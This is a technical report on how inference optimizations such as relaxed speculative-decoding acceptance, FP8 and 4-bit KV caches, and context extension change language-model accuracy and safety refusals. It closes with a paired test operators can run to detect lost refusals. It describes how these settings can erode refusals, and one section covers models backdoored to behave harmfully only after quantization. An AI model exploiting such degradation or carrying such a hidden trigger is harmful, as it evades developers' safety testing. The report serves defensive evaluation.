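Mentored decoding, in the simplified form tested here, is the same as the lenience rule, with ℓ = 0.25 at its most relaxed setting. The fuzzy rule accepts a draft token outright when the two models' distributions are similar enough. The cascade's optimal rule accepts it outright when the draft model is about as confident in its top token as the target is.

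The effect was uneven. The median answer grew by only 8%, and the engine needed more rounds than with exact acceptance in 114 of the 360 cells. Two model pairs account for much of the mean increase in length. Both use Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with an EAGLE head, a small network that drafts from the target's internal states. Their answers were about three times as long as under exact acceptance, and between 4 and 13 times as long under CACTUS. Without these two pairs, the average increase in length falls from a factor of 1.54 to about 1.22, which is less than the gain in tokens per round (about 1.31), and the number of rounds drops by about 8%. Whether longer answers cancel the whole gain therefore depends on the model pair, although they cancel a good part of it in most cases.

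### Lost accuracy

Five of the six benchmarks have graded answers, which gives 300 cells with an accuracy score. Accuracy fell by at least two points in 198 of them. Some of these drops would have occurred by chance, because the tests have 30 to 150 problems and each problem was run once. The cascade's token rule lost at least two points in 22 of 60 cells, even though its average loss was half a point. The average losses of 14 to 21 points for CACTUS, the fuzzy rule and the cascade's optimal rule are far too large to be due to chance.

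The settings that saved rounds often lowered accuracy too much to be useful. On LiveCodeBench, CACTUS cut one distilled reasoning model's rounds by 56%, but accuracy fell from 58% to 2%. On AIME24, it cut Qwen3-8B's rounds by 45%, and accuracy fell from 70% to 23%. Wang, Xu and colleagues also looked for the fastest setting that kept accuracy within two points of exact acceptance for the two pairs they studied most closely. Such a setting existed in 29 of 50 cells, and the median saving was 4% of the rounds.

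Some of the lost accuracy comes from unfinished answers. The share of runs that reached the token limit rose from a median of 4% to 11%. In a follow-up, the researchers forced thinking to end in 1,132 relaxed runs that were still in the thinking phase near the limit, and the number of correct answers rose from 126 to 439. This did not recover speed, because these runs had already used most of their tokens.

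The results also depend on the sampling settings. The main tests used a temperature of 1.0 and allowed every token in the vocabulary. In a repeat of two benchmarks with Qwen3-8B's recommended settings, which lower the temperature to 0.6 and exclude unlikely tokens, CACTUS, mentored decoding and the token rule no longer lengthened answers noticeably and roughly kept their accuracy, but they saved only 4–7% of the rounds. The other two rules still failed. On LiveCodeBench, accuracy fell from 67% to 10% under the fuzzy rule and to zero under the cascade's optimal rule. This check covers only one model and two benchmarks, but it suggests that some rules do less harm than the main tests indicate when operators use the developer's recommended sampling settings.

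### Why the answers grow

Wang, Xu and colleagues traced individual tokens in some of GPT-OSS-20B's answers. Exact acceptance would have rejected 7% to 24% of the draft tokens that the relaxed rules accepted. Under four of the five rules, the target model assigned these extra tokens a median probability of 1% to 9%. For tokens that both the relaxed and the exact rule accepted, the median was at least 78%.

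With the largest limit in these tests, 0.35, the CACTUS formula raises a token's probability from 0.1% to about 2.7%, or 27 times the original. If the sampling settings exclude the token, its probability is zero and the formula adds nothing, which probably explains why CACTUS did so much better under Qwen's recommended settings.

In models that reason before answering, most of the added text went into the reasoning. On GSM8K, at least half of the extra tokens came after the model had written the correct answer, while on the much harder AIME24, most came before it. The study does not explain why unlikely tokens lengthen the reasoning rather than shorten it. Raising the temperature from 1.0 to 1.2 had a similar effect even under exact acceptance, making GPT-OSS-20B's GSM8K answers 27% longer.

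### The cascade rule that kept its accuracy

The token rule starts with an allowed set, made up of the tokens whose target probability is at least a fixed fraction of the top token's. It accepts every proposal in the set. For other proposals it is stricter than exact acceptance, because it compares them with a scaled-down copy of the target distribution. If η is one minus the draft model's total probability for the allowed tokens, the output distribution is:

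- q(x) + ηp(x) for an allowed token
- ηp(x) for any other token

In the earlier example, the target model assigns a probability of 0.7 to a refusing token and 0.3 to a complying token, while the draft model assigns them 0.4 and 0.6. With a fraction of 0.5, only the refusing token is in the set, so η is 0.6. The answer then starts with a refusal 82% of the time and with compliance 18% of the time, compared with 70% and 30% under exact acceptance, so the rule moves the output away from the draft model. With a fraction of 0.2, the most relaxed setting in the study, both tokens are in the set and the output matches the draft model, at 40% and 60%. If the target model assigned the complying token only 8%, that token would fall outside the set at this fraction too, and its output probability would be 4.8%.

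The rule accepts a draft token only if it is already likely under the target model. In the traced answers, the extra tokens it admitted were typically the target's most or second most probable token, with a median probability of 29%. It also admitted the fewest extra tokens, so tokens per round rose by only 11%.

Over five runs of AIME24, GPT-OSS-20B averaged 79% with exact acceptance and 69% with the token rule. The error ranges overlap, since the test has only 30 problems, but the token rule scored lower in every run. On the same test, Qwen3-8B scored 72% with exact acceptance and 73% with the token rule.

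### The right baseline

Acceptance rules that exclude unlikely tokens should also be compared with a target model that excludes them, because this truncation often improves answers under any acceptance rule. Earlier papers on Medusa's typical acceptance and on speculative cascades compared their methods with sampling from the target model's whole vocabulary, which standard speculative decoding reproduces. They therefore attributed gains from truncation to their acceptance rules.

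*Revisiting Lossy Verification in Speculative Decoding* therefore compared each rule with exact acceptance under the same truncation. For speculative cascades, the gap grew with the difficulty of the test, from 0.38 points on GSM8K to 6.67 on AIME. The AIME figure is less reliable because it equals only two problems on a 30-problem exam.

The paper's broader tests use EAGLE-3, which drafts several alternative continuations at once, with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct as the target model. They cover mathematics (MATH), programming (MBPP+), knowledge in many languages (INCLUDE) and the use of software tools (BFCL). Each score for a truncated method is an average over several settings.

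| Method | MATH | MBPP+ | INCLUDE | BFCL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact acceptance, no truncation | 73.2 | 59.3 | 35.5 | 86.0 |
| Exact acceptance, min-p truncation | 76.9 | 61.8 | 37.0 | 86.6 |
| Speculative cascade, same truncation | 76.2 | 60.7 | 33.3 | 85.4 |
| Exact acceptance, entropy-based truncation | 76.1 | 62.2 | 36.7 | 86.3 |
| Typical acceptance, same truncation | 69.8 | 56.9 | 27.9 | 81.4 |

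On MATH, the cascade scores 0.7 points below the second row, which is the fair comparison, and 3.0 points above the first. Typical acceptance scores 5 to 9 points below its proper baseline, but on MATH it generates about 16% more tokens per second.

The paper also proves that under EAGLE-3 some distortion remains however good the draft model is, because in its analysis the output puts all its probability on the proposed token. In standard speculative decoding, the draft model samples its proposals, so a draft model close to the target produces nearly the right mixture of allowed tokens.

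The same objection applies to the token rule's good results, because the main tests by Wang, Xu and colleagues also compared it with untruncated sampling. Their check with Qwen3-8B's recommended settings is fairer because it truncates in both cases. In that check, the token rule roughly matched the baseline's accuracy with about 5% fewer rounds, scoring 78% against 79% on GSM8K and 68% against 67% on LiveCodeBench.

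*Revisiting Lossy Verification in Speculative Decoding* tested rules that blend the two models' distributions, using Qwen2.5-72B with a draft model of 0.5 billion parameters. On MBPP+, exact acceptance solved 75.7% of the problems at 5.42 tokens per step. A strong blend without a ceiling on overrated tokens reached 9.15 tokens per step but solved only 50.3%. With the ceiling, a blend of the same strength solved 75.9%. The ceiling preserved accuracy by rejecting most of the extra tokens the blend would have accepted, so the rate was 5.59 tokens per step, only 3% more than with exact acceptance.

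On MATH, a judge trained mostly on mathematics beat exact acceptance in both speed and accuracy over a wide range of settings, but its advantage mostly disappeared on the other benchmarks. Changing the training mixture from mostly mathematics to mostly programming lowered the average score on INCLUDE from 63% to 44%, partly because the second judge accepted far more tokens. A judge's safety on one kind of request is therefore weak evidence of its safety on another.

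### Weak and strong draft models

Xia and colleagues tested a similar range of rules on larger target models and ran about a thousand queries for each setting, so their accuracy figures are less noisy. They paired Qwen3.5-27B with its built-in MTP module, and Qwen3-32B with draft models of 0.6 billion and 8 billion parameters. The benchmarks were AIME24, GPQA Diamond and LiveCodeBench.

The MTP module worked well as a draft model under exact acceptance but poorly under relaxed rules. It was trained to predict the target's next few tokens, not to write coherent text by itself. Exact acceptance discards its bad guesses at the right rate, but a relaxed rule lets more of them into the answer. Only CACTUS and mentored decoding gave a useful trade-off between speed and accuracy with this module. Rules that accept the draft model's tokens outright lost accuracy without saving time, partly because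 the answers rambled. The 8-billion-parameter draft model sometimes allowed extra speed with no measurable loss, but a draft model that large is slow enough to cancel much of the benefit. The module's poor performance under relaxed rules is a problem for operators because developers increasingly release models with a built-in module, and some serving software supports no other draft model for them.

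Wang, Xu and colleagues found the same pattern with EAGLE heads, which lengthened answers far more often than separate draft models from the target's own family did. The two studies differ on very small draft models. Qwen3-0.6B caused clear losses with the 32B target but reduced accuracy in only 6 of 25 cells with the 8B target, perhaps because its distribution is closer to that of the 8B model.

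Xia and colleagues found that changing the number of draft tokens, which does not alter the output distribution, affected speed about as much as relaxing the acceptance rule did. They also found that relaxation settings did not carry over between tasks. The mildest CACTUS setting reduced accuracy much more on AIME24 than on GPQA, so an operator who tunes a relaxed rule on one benchmark has to test it again on every other kind of work the model does, which exact acceptance does not in principle require.

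### NVIDIA's tests on DeepSeek-R1

TensorRT-LLM relaxes acceptance only while DeepSeek-R1 is thinking. In NVIDIA's tests, drafting with exact acceptance made the model 2.16 times as fast as no drafting at all, and the relaxed rule raised this to 2.33 times, a further gain of about 8%. The company describes the cost as a "slight accuracy drop". NVIDIA's *Pushing Latency Boundaries* gives accuracy on seven datasets:

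| Dataset | Strict | Relaxed thinking | Change in points | Questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 84.0% | 81.2% | −2.8 | 12,032 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 9.0% | 9.0% | 0.0 | 2,684 |
| MATH-500 | 96.0% | 96.2% | +0.2 | 500 |
| SciCode | 36.0% | 39.0% | +3.0 | 338 |
| LiveCodeBench | 62.0% | 66.0% | +4.0 | 315 |
| GPQA Diamond | 71.0% | 69.2% | −1.8 | 198 |
| AIME 2024 | 68.0% | 74.0% | +6.0 | 30 |

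The simple average of the seven scores rises by about a point, which is misleading because the gains are on small datasets, where two runs of the same system often differ by this much. MMLU-Pro has over 12,000 questions, so its drop of 2.8 points, or about 340 more wrong answers, is very unlikely to be chance.

The speed figures also do not account for changes in answer length, because NVIDIA measured tokens per second. It used ten requests with about 1,000 tokens of input and 2,000 of output. If the relaxed rule made DeepSeek-R1's thinking 8% longer, the extra tokens would cancel the time saved. None of the seven datasets tests refusals.

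### Refusals

The other studies also don't show whether a relaxed rule turns refusals into answers, because they graded mathematics, programming, science questions, tool use and chat. A relaxed rule could have this effect because it brings some of the draft model's behavior into the answer, and a draft model may be less inclined to refuse than its target. A small chat model has usually had some safety training, but an MTP module or EAGLE head has only learned to predict the target's tokens, and how well it predicts refusals depends on whether its training data contained any.

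Unlikely tokens accepted under relaxed rules could matter a great deal at the start of an answer. In the running example, suppose the target model gives the complying token a probability of only 1%, while the draft model still gives it 60%. Under CACTUS with a limit of 0.35, the answer would begin with compliance about 9% of the time. Real draft models may agree with their targets much more closely on harmful prompts, which would make the change small.

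An operator can check this without turning on relaxation, because the acceptance rate under exact acceptance with random sampling measures the distance between the two models. The operator can run harmful prompts and record how often the engine accepts the first draft token. If the rate is 97%, the average distance is 0.03, and interpolation, lenience or a judge can shift the first token's distribution by at most three percentage points on average over those prompts. Later tokens can add to this shift. The acceptance rate on ordinary traffic can't replace this test, because the two models may have similar output distributions on arithmetic but different ones on harmful prompts.

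*SafeSpec*, a paper from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, adds a safety check to speculative decoding. A small classifier added to the target model checks draft tokens in the same pass that verifies them. When the classifier detects unsafe text, the engine goes back, samples several alternatives and continues from a safe one. On Qwen3-32B, this reduced the success rate of jailbreaks by 15% while keeping a 2.06x speedup.

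This result doesn't isolate the effect of the acceptance rule either, because the improvement comes from an added classifier and a new way of resampling. Measuring that effect would require running the same target and draft models on the same harmful prompts, once with exact and once with relaxed acceptance. The scoring would also have to account for relaxed runs that reach the token limit before the reasoning ends, and so contain neither a refusal nor a harmful answer. A keyword counter would record such a run as a lost refusal, while a classifier for harmful content would record it as safe.

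### Relaxing only the thinking

NVIDIA's tests used strict acceptance for the answers, so the loss on MMLU-Pro must have come through the thinking. The quality of the thinking therefore had some effect on the final answer, although NVIDIA expects it to matter little.

Strict acceptance in the answer preserves the probability that the model refuses given its preceding thinking, but relaxed acceptance during thinking can still change the overall refusal rate. Suppose that, under exact acceptance, the thinking classifies a request as harmful in 90% of runs. If the model refuses in 99% of those runs and 10% of the others, its overall refusal rate is about 90%. If relaxed acceptance during thinking reduces the share of runs that classify the request as harmful to 70%, the refusal rate falls to about 72%, even though every token of the answer has passed the strict test.

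These numbers are invented, and relaxing acceptance during thinking could just as well make a model more cautious. Relaxing it only during thinking prevents the draft model's "Sure" from directly replacing the target's "I" at the start of the answer, but it can't protect a refusal that depends on the reasoning before it.

### Exact acceptance with a damaged target

Exact acceptance reproduces the target model's behavior even when the target is damaged. Xu and colleagues tested speculative decoding with a target whose KV cache they had quantized to 4 bits. The refusal rate fell from 63.2% to 0.0%, while the acceptance rate looked normal.

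The acceptance rate could not have revealed the problem because it measures how closely the draft model agrees with the target as served, without comparing either to the reference configuration. It is also averaged over all tokens, so different behavior at the few tokens that decide a refusal would barely change the average.

An operator who noticed the missing refusals might suspect speculative decoding and turn it off. This would slow the model, but it would keep answering the same harmful prompts until the operator restored the 16-bit cache.

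## What the original developers evaluated

A developer's refusal tests apply to a server only if the server's settings match those of the tests, or differ in ways that don't affect refusals. Whether they match depends partly on who turned on each optimization. The developer can build it into the released model, the engine can apply it by default, a company that re-releases the model can add it, or the operator can turn it on.

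### Engine defaults

Xu and colleagues call KV-cache quantization "a production default" in vLLM, TensorRT-LLM and SGLang, but vLLM and SGLang leave it off by default. As of July 2026, vLLM offered 16 values for `--kv-cache-dtype`, and the default was `auto`, which keeps the model's own data type, usually BF16. SGLang has the same default. Kübler and colleagues advise operators that FP8 is ready to be the default starting point for many deployments, but operators still have to set the flag. Xu and colleagues may mean that most production operators do set it, which could well be true but can't be confirmed from the engines' documentation.

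DeepSeek-V3.2 is an exception because vLLM gives it an FP8 cache unless the operator asks for `bfloat16`. The launch commands in vLLM's *DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp*, a guide to the experimental release, don't set the cache format, so anyone who copies them gets FP8. The guide recommends BF16 for short requests and FP8 for long ones. Its only accuracy figure is a score of about 96% on GSM8K, apparently with the FP8 default. GSM8K's arithmetic problems are short, so the score is weak evidence of accuracy on the long requests for which the guide recommends FP8.

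SGLang also changes some settings according to the model. It turns on TF32 for MiniMax-M2 and GLM-4 but not for most other models. TF32 keeps 10 fraction bits instead of 23 in 32-bit multiplications. For DeepSeek-V3.2, SGLang automatically selects sparse-attention routines, which is correct because DeepSeek trained the model with them. It uses full attention for prompts shorter than 2,048 tokens, where sparse attention would select every token anyway. An operator can raise that threshold to gain speed, but the model then attends to more tokens than it did in training on prompts between 2,048 tokens and the new threshold.

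Context extension normally follows the developer's choice. Unless the operator overrides it, SGLang reads the context length from the model's `config.json` file, which also contains any scaling factor the developer built in.

Speculative decoding is off in vLLM and SGLang until the operator configures it, and both then start with strict acceptance:

| Engine | Default acceptance setting | How the operator can relax it |
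|---|---|---|
| vLLM | `strict` | Another acceptance method |
| SGLang | Two thresholds of 1.0 | Lower thresholds |
| MAX | Relaxed thinking off | One switch |

One of vLLM's other methods, `synthetic`, targets an average acceptance rate set by the operator. This looks like a tool for speed tests, since a preset rate can't in general preserve the target model's distribution. An operator who left it on after a benchmark would serve altered text. SGLang accepts more draft tokens as its thresholds are lowered below 1.0. In Modular's *SpeculativeConfig*, the switch for relaxed thinking is off by default, but the candidate count and margin are set to 10 and 0.6, the values in NVIDIA's example, so an operator who only turns on the switch gets those values. NVIDIA's documentation lists the option for TensorRT-LLM without stating its default.

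None of vLLM's cache options deletes tokens from a request in progress, so eviction policies such as SnapKV need additional software. SGLang's `--radix-eviction-policy` setting only controls which stored prefixes of earlier prompts to discard when memory runs short. The engine recomputes a discarded prefix if a later request needs it, so the setting is lossless.

### Cache formats in re-released models

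Many operators use a smaller version of the model from another company instead of the original developer's files, and this version can come with its own cache settings. NVIDIA, for example, publishes versions with 4-bit weights and a file, `hf_quant_config.json`, that describes the quantization. The file has a cache format field, which can be empty.

In *Add FP8 KV cache quantization*, chenjiel, a member of NVIDIA's Hugging Face organization, edited this file in NVIDIA's version of GLM-5.1, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai. The merged change adds six lines, removes one and has no description. An operator who downloaded the model before the edit and one who downloaded it after could have the same weights but store the cache at different precisions.

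The cache setting can also come from a launch command. NVIDIA's *DeepSeek-V4-Flash-NVFP4* describes a version in which only some weights and intermediate results are in 4 bits. That conversion doesn't include the cache, but the suggested vLLM command sets it to FP8 with `--kv-cache-dtype fp8`. NVIDIA's *DeepSeek V3.2 NVFP4*, a serving recipe, also uses an FP8 cache for decoding.

Engines differ in how they handle a cache format specified in the model's files. NVIDIA's *FP8 KV Cache* describes an engine that detects the format from the model's configuration and turns it on automatically. NVIDIA expects no loss of accuracy "for most use cases". vLLM's *NVIDIA Model Optimizer* explains how vLLM recognizes NVIDIA's files and lists the weight formats it accepts, but doesn't cover the cache field. An operator can't safely infer the cache format from the command line alone and should check what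 the running engine reports.

Even when two operators both use FP8, their scales can differ. vLLM's *Quantized KV Cache* describes three sources for them:

- a fixed value of 1.0
- one batch of random tokens processed at startup, an option that vLLM is phasing out
- a calibration dataset, which vLLM recommends

The example for the third option calibrates on 512 ordinary chat conversations, each cut off at 2,048 tokens, and saves the scales in a new set of model files. This calibration can't show whether harmful or very long prompts produce keys outside the calibrated range.

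The name e4m3 is also ambiguous. NVIDIA gives its largest number as 448, while SGLang's *Quantized KV cache* gives 240. The limit of 240 belongs to a variant that some AMD GPUs use, including the MI300, for which vLLM converts weights and scales.

### The developers' own tests

A reader can't tell whether a model card's refusal score applies to a particular server without knowing the cache precision, attention method, context-scaling factor and acceptance rule used in the test. Engine makers and hardware companies can't supply this information for the original developer, and there appears to be no published survey of which model cards include it. It is therefore unclear whether Qwen, DeepSeek, OpenAI, Meta and Mistral recorded these settings in their safety tests of open-weight models, though there is some evidence about individual settings.

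Qwen's warning about static YaRN includes no refusal rates. DeepSeek's comparison of V3.2-Exp with its predecessor covers the attention method but not how either model's refusals change between a 16-bit and an 8-bit cache.

For OpenAI's gpt-oss models, SGLang's developers published accuracy results with coarser caches. They also tested larger models from DeepSeek and Qwen:

| Model | Test | 16-bit cache | FP8 cache | FP4 cache |
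|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | GSM8K | 91.6% | 91.6% | 91.5% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | AIME25 | 75.3% | 76.7% | 35.3% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | GPQA Diamond | 50.8% | 54.3% | 32.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | AIME25 | 50.7% | 49.3% | 40.0% |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | AIME25 | 77.3% | 73.3% | 60.0% |

With SGLang's FP4 cache, GPT-OSS-120B's accuracy was almost unchanged on GSM8K but fell by more than half on AIME25, which shows that an easy test can miss a large loss of accuracy on a harder one. SGLang labels the cache experimental and these results preliminary. Its developers did not report results on refusals.

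Outside researchers have tested Meta's Llama models and Mistral's models under many of these runtime optimizations. We found no statement from either company about the runtime settings used in its safety tests, but this is weak evidence that none exists because we did not read their model cards systematically.

OpenAI and Anthropic publish system cards, which report safety tests of their new closed models. Since both companies also serve these models, they could run the tests on the serving stack their customers use. It is unverified whether any of their 2026 system cards states that they did. A statement that the company tested "the deployed model" would not confirm this, because it could refer to the weights alone. The company could also change the cache precision after publishing the card without changing the model's name.

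The table below lists who enables each optimization and who has tested it. "None found" means a limited search turned up no published test comparing refusals with the optimization on and off. Developers may have run such tests privately.

| Optimization | Who enables it | Who published accuracy tests | Who published refusal tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| KV-cache quantization | Usually the operator; vLLM for DeepSeek-V3.2; sometimes the company that re-releases a model | Kübler and colleagues; Kurtić and colleagues; SGLang | Xu and colleagues |
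| Cache eviction | The operator, with additional software | Chen, Geh and colleagues; Nawrot and colleagues | Chen, Zhou and colleagues; Ma and colleagues; Ni and Lao |
| Sparse attention added after training | The operator | Jiang and colleagues; Tang and colleagues; Nawrot and colleagues | None found |
| Sparse attention built in by training | The developer; the engine selects it automatically | DeepSeek | None found |
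| Low-precision attention | The operator, often by choosing an FP8 cache | Kübler and colleagues | None found |
| Context extension | The developer if trained in; otherwise the operator | Peng and colleagues; Kobayashi and colleagues | None found |
| Relaxed acceptance | The operator | NVIDIA; Xia and colleagues; Wang, Xu and colleagues | None found |

DeepSeek is the only original developer in the accuracy column that tested its own released model. The refusal column contains only outside researchers.

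Xu and colleagues' study is the main evidence on cache quantization and refusals. They tested eleven models with 3.8 to 72 billion parameters on 1,894 prompts and found no number of bits that was safe for every model. The precision at which refusals collapsed differed by as much as four bits between model families. Most of their measurements used simulated quantization, but they also tested Qwen2.5-7B in vLLM with a real FP8 cache in e5m2 format. The refusal flip rate was 30.3%, about 150 times the rate for simulated 8-bit quantization with evenly spaced levels (so roughly 0.2%).

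Two 8-bit caches can therefore behave very differently, but the result probably overstates the risk of the usual FP8 setting. Xu and colleagues call e5m2 standard, but vLLM's `fp8` value selects e4m3, and SGLang recommends e4m3 for accuracy. Qwen2.5-7B is also an unusually hard case because its keys have extreme outliers. The most useful follow-up would be to repeat the test with e4m3 on several model families.

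### How much a developer should test

Developers have good reasons not to test every setting. For example, exact speculative decoding has been proven to preserve the target model's distribution. vLLM's developers also test that samples from the acceptance routine converge to that distribution and that greedy answers match those produced without drafting, so rerunning thousands of harmful prompts would add little. For settings that do change the output, the developer of an open-weight model has no control over the hardware or the users, while the operator knows both.

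The number of combinations is also large. Ten cache formats, three scaling factors, two attention methods and two acceptance rules give 120 configurations, before counting different GPUs, draft models and engine versions.

The argument from proof is sound, but the proof covers only the acceptance rule, not the damage a coarse cache does to the target model. The argument that operators choose the settings is weaker when the engine applies an FP8 cache automatically or the operator copies a command from official documentation, because the operator may not know there was a choice. Even an operator who wants to check the effect needs to know the reference configuration, which only the developer can provide.

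The number of combinations need not prevent developers from testing them. Testing 120 configurations on 500 prompts each would take 60,000 answers. Prasad and Pal (2026) collected about 322,000 answers over 161 configurations of nine models for *The Joint Effect of Quantization and Sampling Temperature on LLM Safety Alignment*. The same number of answers from a much larger reasoning model would cost far more, but a developer doesn't need to test all 120 configurations. It could publish its reference configuration, which takes almost no effort, and test the few settings that engines enable automatically or that its documentation suggests. Operators who choose other settings would then have a baseline to test against.

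### Why separate tests can miss a combined effect

Testing each optimization separately would greatly reduce the number of runs, but it can miss problems that appear only in combination. Suppose a model decodes greedily, and on some harmful prompt the refusing token scores 2.0 higher than the complying token. An FP8 cache reduces this lead by 1.2, and a YaRN factor of 4 reduces it by 1.1. The model still refuses with either change alone, so separate tests would find no problem on this prompt. If the effects add up, the complying token leads by 0.3 with both changes, and the model answers.

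The same problem applies to distances between distributions. Let P₀ be the output distribution under the reference configuration, P_A the distribution with optimization A, and P_AB the distribution with both A and B. Then:

TV(P₀, P_AB) ≤ TV(P₀, P_A) + TV(P_A, P_AB)

The second term is the effect of adding B when A is already on. Testing B against the reference configuration measures TV(P₀, P_B) instead, so adding the results of separate tests of A and B does not bound their combined effect.

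Prasad and Pal provide some evidence that combined effects can be milder than feared. They tested nine models with weights at 16, 8 and 4 bits and six temperatures from 0 to 1, and used six models to judge the answers. Lower precision and higher temperature together mostly did no more damage than the sum of their separate effects. For seven of the nine models, attacks succeeded no more often with 4-bit weights than with 16-bit weights. SmolLM3-3B, the weakest model to begin with, fared worst, with its attack success rate rising from 18.5% to 36.0%.

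These tests covered weight quantization and temperature, so they don't show how a coarse cache interacts with YaRN or relaxed acceptance. Safety tests also need to account for random sampling, because at a temperature of 1.0, Prasad and Pal's measure of unstable safety decisions reached 53.0% for one of the vulnerable models, even though average attack success changed only modestly.

### Behavior hidden until compression

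The changes described so far are accidental, but someone could also train a model to behave well under one configuration and badly under another. Researchers have demonstrated this for weight quantization. The published model passes tests at full precision and behaves harmfully only after a user converts the weights to fewer bits, so testing the original file gives no assurance about the converted one.

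No comparable demonstration has turned up for cache quantization, eviction, sparse attention, context extension or relaxed acceptance. Such an attack may still be possible, because each of these also changes the model's computation or output in a partly predictable way, but it would be premature to treat it as an established threat. Under exact acceptance, a tampered draft model could only slow the target model down.

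### A paired test for operators

An operator can measure whether its configuration changes refusals without knowing which optimization is responsible. To do this, it runs the same prompts under the reference configuration and the full combination of settings users will get, then compares the answers.

1. Record both configurations, including the engine version, GPU type, cache format and scales, attention routine, position settings, draft model, acceptance rule and sampling settings. If the developer has not published a reference configuration, use the released weights with a 16-bit cache, the attention and position settings in the model's files, and no relaxed acceptance.
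2. Run a large set of harmful prompts under the reference configuration and keep 500 that the model refuses. Include some as long as real requests, with the safety instructions near the beginning, because several optimizations have little effect on short text.
3. Run those 500 prompts again under the reference configuration. This repeat run measures how many refusals change when no setting has.
4. Run them under the full production configuration, with a realistic number of simultaneous requests.
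5. Score all the answers with a keyword counter and with a model that judges whether the answer gives harmful help. Read the answers on which they disagree, and count unfinished or incoherent answers separately.
6. Run a set of harmless prompts through both configurations too, to check whether the model has started to refuse them or lost the ability to answer.

The important comparison is between the production run and the repeat run. The first run selected the prompts, so its refusal rate is 100%, and almost any later run will look worse. If batching alone changes about 0.16% of verdicts, as Kadadekar estimated for three small models, the repeat run should contain about one change in 500. SGLang's `--enable-deterministic-inference` flag can reduce this noise by turning on batch-invariant routines, but it also changes the configuration, so an operator who doesn't use it in production should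 leave it off for the final run.

Suppose the model answers 2 of the 500 prompts in the repeat run and 14 in the production run, with one prompt in both groups. The refusal flip rate is 0.4% in the repeat run and 2.8% in production. Thirteen prompts changed only in production, and one changed only in the repeat run. If the settings made no difference, each of these 14 prompts would be equally likely to have changed in either run, and a split at least this uneven would occur about 0.2% of the time. The operator can be fairly confident that the production settings weaken refusals.

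If the production run has no flips at all, the true rate could still be above zero. With a true flip rate of p, the probability of seeing no flips in n independent prompts is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives the highest rate consistent with the result at 95% confidence:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n

| Refused prompts with no flips | Upper bound on the flip rate |
|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% |
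| 100 | 3.0% |
| 500 | 0.6% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

A bound of 0.6% may not be good enough, since a service that refuses 10,000 harmful requests a day could answer up to 60 of them. The bound assumes that the prompts are a random sample of the requests in question and that the judges are right. Five hundred variations on ten requests provide much less evidence than 500 different requests, and an attacker will look for the prompts that flip from a refusal to an answer. At a positive temperature, the operator should run each prompt several times under both configurations.

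Xu and colleagues offer a 20-prompt diagnostic to identify how a coarse cache damages a model and which repair to try. An operator could use it after the paired test has found a problem, but the table shows that such a small test can't replace the paired test. Their full procedure takes about 35 minutes of GPU time and recovered up to 97% of the lost safety behavior, with at most 7% more memory.

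To find the cause, the operator can start with all the optimizations on and turn them off one at a time. If the cache is responsible, vLLM's `--kv-cache-dtype-skip-layers` flag can keep the most sensitive layers at 16 bits, so the operator might still keep some of the memory saving. The operator should repeat the test after an engine upgrade, a change of GPU or a new draft model under relaxed acceptance, since any of these can change the answers while the model's name and weights stay the same.
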